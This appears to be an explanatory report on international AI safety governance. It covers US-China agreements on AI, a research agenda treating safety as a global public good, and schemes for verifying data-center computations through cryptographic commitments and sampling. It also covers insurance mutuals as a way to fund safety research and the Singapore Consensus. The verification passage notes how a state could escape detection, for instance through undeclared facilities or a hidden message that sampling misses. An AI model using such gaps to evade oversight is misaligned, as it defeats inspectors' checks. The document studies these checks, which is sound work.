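The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the 2024 agreement, which concerned nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither agreement requires a state to share a safety method.

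Competition continued alongside these talks. The United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip dispute as unresolved. Trump also used the visit to oppose global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* discusses the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has been promoting. The US government seems more willing to make limited arrangements directly with China than to join a larger body.

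The planned cooperation fits the risk ratings fairly well. An incident channel is a kind of protocol, and the two sides can use it without opening their models to each other. Exchanging testing practices is riskier, but the two countries could leave out techniques that reveal a model's most dangerous abilities.

But even a simple channel needs rules. Bucknall and colleagues argue that countries must agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and what information to share with whom. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without such rules, a government could keep quiet about an incident that embarrassed a leading company or revealed a weakness in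 a military system, and still claim to have kept the agreement.

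## Which questions did the authors leave for researchers, and what has been answered?

The research agenda that Blomquist and colleagues propose has 28 entries in seven groups.

| Group | Entries | What the entries ask |
|---|---|---|
| Core universal needs | 6 | Which risks need collective action, how safe AI must be everywhere, and which freedoms need protection |
| Elements of AI safety | 3 | Which tests, monitoring systems and standards are public goods, and whether they are national or global ones |
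| Governance levels and distribution | 3 | How to include more countries without weakening safety standards or the responsibility of leading developers |
| Governance mechanisms | 4 | How to handle the safety-capability paradox, protect secrets during verification and give weaker states a real say |
| Implementation and actor response | 5 | How governments, companies and others react to the "global public good" label |
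| Measurement and metrics | 3 | How to tell safety progress from safety-washing, and who benefits from safety measures |
| Technical and economic considerations | 4 | How to share safety advances without spreading capabilities, and who should pay |

The authors call these priority areas but do not rank them. Some entries overlap. For example, two of the five questions on actor response concern how people in different cultural and political settings interpret the label. Others matter to almost the whole list, such as "What minimum safety requirements must be universally guaranteed" to prevent catastrophic accidents or misuse. Without some answer to that question, governments can't know how much safety work to fund or what to check.

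Some of the questions are about values and others are about facts. No experiment could settle "What critical freedoms must be protected?", but historians could investigate "To what extent has the framing of global public goods driven collective action?" Many questions involve both. For instance, researchers can estimate how much a safety requirement would reduce the risk of an accident, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

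### Development and unequal power

Many entries concern the gap between the few countries that build advanced AI and the many that mainly use it. Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to worry that safety requirements will limit or delay their access to AI and the economic growth it could bring. For example, a poor country's hospitals might have to wait longer for a diagnostic tool because of risks that a foreign company created.

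Developing countries made a similar complaint in climate negotiations because they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industrialization. Negotiators responded by writing "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN's main climate treaty. Under this principle, every country shares the duty to protect the climate, but countries that contributed more to the problem, or can afford more, have to do more.

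For AI, the principle would put the strictest duties on countries with leading developers. This may be easier than in climate policy, because every country produces emissions but most have no frontier developer to restrict. Developers could move to countries with lighter duties, though, so a country's obligations would have to grow with its AI industry.

Rich countries could also offer something in return. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts weapons and promotes cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly provide chips, training for specialists or access to finished models. The state providing them would still have to accept some risk of misuse.

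Critics object that the language of public goods can hide unequal power. Blomquist and colleagues cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that rules that look neutral can let powerful states control weaker ones, for instance by imposing the same duties on countries that did not contribute equally to the problem. They also cite an account of the Paris climate negotiations in which powerful states pushed to reduce the binding commitments that mattered most to small, vulnerable states.

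Critics discussing COVID-19 vaccines have also argued that the concept limits governments to fixing market failures. That can draw attention away from who gets access to the good and why others do not.

Neither criticism refutes the economic definition, which doesn't specify who should write the rules or pay for the good. But both are reasons to be careful with the label, since a government could use it to present its preferred rules as being in everyone's interest.

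An unequal start would matter less if safe AI transformed every economy, but Blomquist and colleagues argue that relying on this is probably too risky for developing countries. Even if AI does create abundance, these countries are not guaranteed a share. If they have no role in AI development and safety rules now, they could miss the early benefits and lose their say in later decisions. However, the authors do not estimate how much safety requirements would cost poorer countries, and some requirements could help these countries by making imported systems more reliable.

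### Can states check each other without exposing secrets?

One question is how verification could "enable the sharing of safety advances while protecting legitimate security interests". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has historically been crucial to making verification politically acceptable.

Harack and colleagues published the most detailed answer four months after the original report. Harack and Trager worked on both. The later study examines several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example, that developers can train large models across many small data centers and that militaries will use AI for secret work. The table shows how far the authors think states could verify each kind of agreement.

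| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

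These are expert judgments, not results from trials. The most important change is for data centers, where the authors propose a way to check a state's computations without seeing its data:

1. Hardware in the state's data center converts the data from its computations into short codes, called cryptographic commitments, which go to the inspecting state. The codes do not reveal the data, but altered data would not match them.
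2. The state later sends the data to a neutral data center that both sides helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there check that the data match the codes.
4. They run the inspecting state's tests on the data and report only the results.
5. The neutral data center deletes the data.

The tests may need to stay secret too. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to pass without making it safer.

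Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the first step. It would sit on a data center's connections to the outside world and compute a code for everything that passes through. The inspecting state would receive only the codes, and the other state could watch the link carrying them to make sure nothing else leaked out.

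The inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of every one. If a share p of the records is false, a sample of k records has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of including at least one false record. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Sampling would therefore catch a state that lied about a lot of its traffic, but probably not one that hid a single short message.

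Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Their paper presents a design and a feasibility assessment, so engineers still have to show that the device works in an operating data center.

Some of the technology already exists. Confidential computing, available on recent Nvidia chips, lets one party run agreed code on private data and prove that the result is genuine. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on data they kept private from each other. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates checking which model produced an answer as feasible in the near term, but finds that developers still need to build this into their commercial services.

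Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. This limitation is serious because those two states' cooperation matters most. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals might trust verification tools more if they developed them together.

Harack and colleagues' proposal also can't, on its own, verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. This matters more now that AI agents routinely use them. It can't check undeclared data centers either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden facilities will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI requires less computing power.

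All this helps a state check whether a rival is following rules, but the agenda asks about sharing safety advances. According to Harack and colleagues, the recipient of such advances needs to know that the information is genuine and complete. The recipient can test some findings by repeating an experiment or checking a proof, but it may be impossible to show that the sender has held nothing back.

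They give the example of US technology for controlling nuclear weapons. When the United States considered sharing it with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans block the use of Pakistan's weapons, and neither side had a way to settle the doubt.

Better verification would also do little to stop the recipient from misusing what it learns, which is why the table gives sharing knowledge the same rating now and in five years. So researchers have made progress on designing inspections, but much less on making it safe to give a rival something useful.

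### Who could pay for safety research?

Another question is "What funding mechanisms could address the free-rider problem in safety research" while giving everyone fair access to safety measures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, by Cristian Trout, offers a detailed answer to the funding part with its insurance proposal.

Trout recommends a law that would require a few frontier developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophic risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and could not buy it from an insurer that it alone owned. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so the developers would have a reason to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

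A mutual would have to pay for an accident at any of its members, so it would gain from research that made all of them safer. A looser law would do much less. Trout expects that if it required many companies to have only $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, insurers would compete on price and wait for data on losses, while the largest AI companies would insure themselves.

The main precedent is the US nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realized that one company's mistake could ruin the reputation of them all. They created an institute to inspect plants and share good practices, and they also created a mutual insurer. The insurer now requires policyholders to belong to the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

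It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to insurance. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's license. The plants already had liability insurance from an investor-owned insurer before the accident, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better. But the owners may also have become more careful because they had seen an accident.

The amount of money for research is also uncertain. At an illustrative premium of 10%, a developer with $2 billion of cover would pay $200 million a year, most of which might have to go into reserves for claims. Trout also doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to their customers' existing products. Work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents or testing for dangerous capabilities is more likely to be funded.

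Insurers may also set the wrong price. They have done fairly well with risks they knew about but found hard to estimate, and badly with risks they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Trout replies that governments did not foresee those attacks either, and that insurers can require precautions even when they can't price a risk precisely. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

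The larger gap is international, because a national law could stop American developers from free-riding on each other but would not make foreign developers or governments contribute. The mutual would also have little reason to give its findings to companies that don't pay premiums. The research might be closer to a club good than a global public good unless the law required the mutual to publish it.

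### What do scientists agree to share?

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included government staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A planning committee drafted a list of research priorities from earlier agendas, and the participants commented on several versions. The final version covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after they are built.

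Within these areas, the document identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share even with competitors. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. An accident hurts the whole industry, and some safety advances give a company little competitive advantage. Examples include certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations.

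Risk thresholds are one example. Developers might agree on how much help a model can give with a cyberattack before it needs stronger safeguards. Knowing that threshold would help a competitor decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but wouldn't help it build a better model.

If this reasoning is right, companies should need little persuasion to share such work once it exists. But agreeing on what to share solves only part of the free-riding problem, because someone still has to pay for the work.

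The participants also spoke for themselves, not for their employers or governments, so their agreement doesn't commit anyone to share anything. *The Singapore Consensus* is better evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on a list than that their governments will act on it. It leaves out policy research, and its account of mutual interest draws on Bucknall and colleagues. Five of the participants also co-wrote the report by Blomquist and colleagues.

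Scientists updated the priorities at a second meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. They made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate area of research, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Some of this work should be relatively easy to share. A better way to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, doesn't require access to anyone's AI model.

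### Does calling safety a global public good change anything?

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that calling AI safety a global public good could encourage governments to cooperate by showing that national and global interests overlap. The label could also put off governments that dislike giving international bodies authority over them. Its effect, which they do not test, may therefore differ between countries.

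Siegel, Blomquist and colleagues claim that presenting clean air and freedom from disease as basic needs helped bring about collective action. But one of the two works they cite for this is about what motivates individuals to limit climate change, and a message that persuades someone to drive less may not persuade a government to sign a treaty.

International statements from 2024 are not much better evidence, because they use the idea differently. Scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good and focused on technical safeguards. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy experts, emphasized scientific understanding of AI, while a Chinese report released in Shanghai emphasized shared knowledge about governance. Two governments could endorse the label and still disagree about what to provide. The signatories also probably favored cooperation already.

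Some evidence suggests that how safety research is described affects support for it. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said society should give such research more or much more priority. When the examples in the description included biased AI decisions, overall support was about the same, but fewer experts chose "much more". The survey did not test the public-good label or cover cooperation between countries.

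Researchers could test the label's effect by showing officials in several countries the same plan for joint safety testing, described at random as a global public good, a national security measure or simply a testing plan. They could then ask how much money each official would contribute and which results their country should share. If the security version increased spending but reduced sharing, that would support Blomquist and colleagues' concern about the security framing.

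But officials who promise cooperation in a survey don't have to follow through. Researchers would get more convincing evidence by varying the wording of real invitations to joint testing and counting how many institutions accept.
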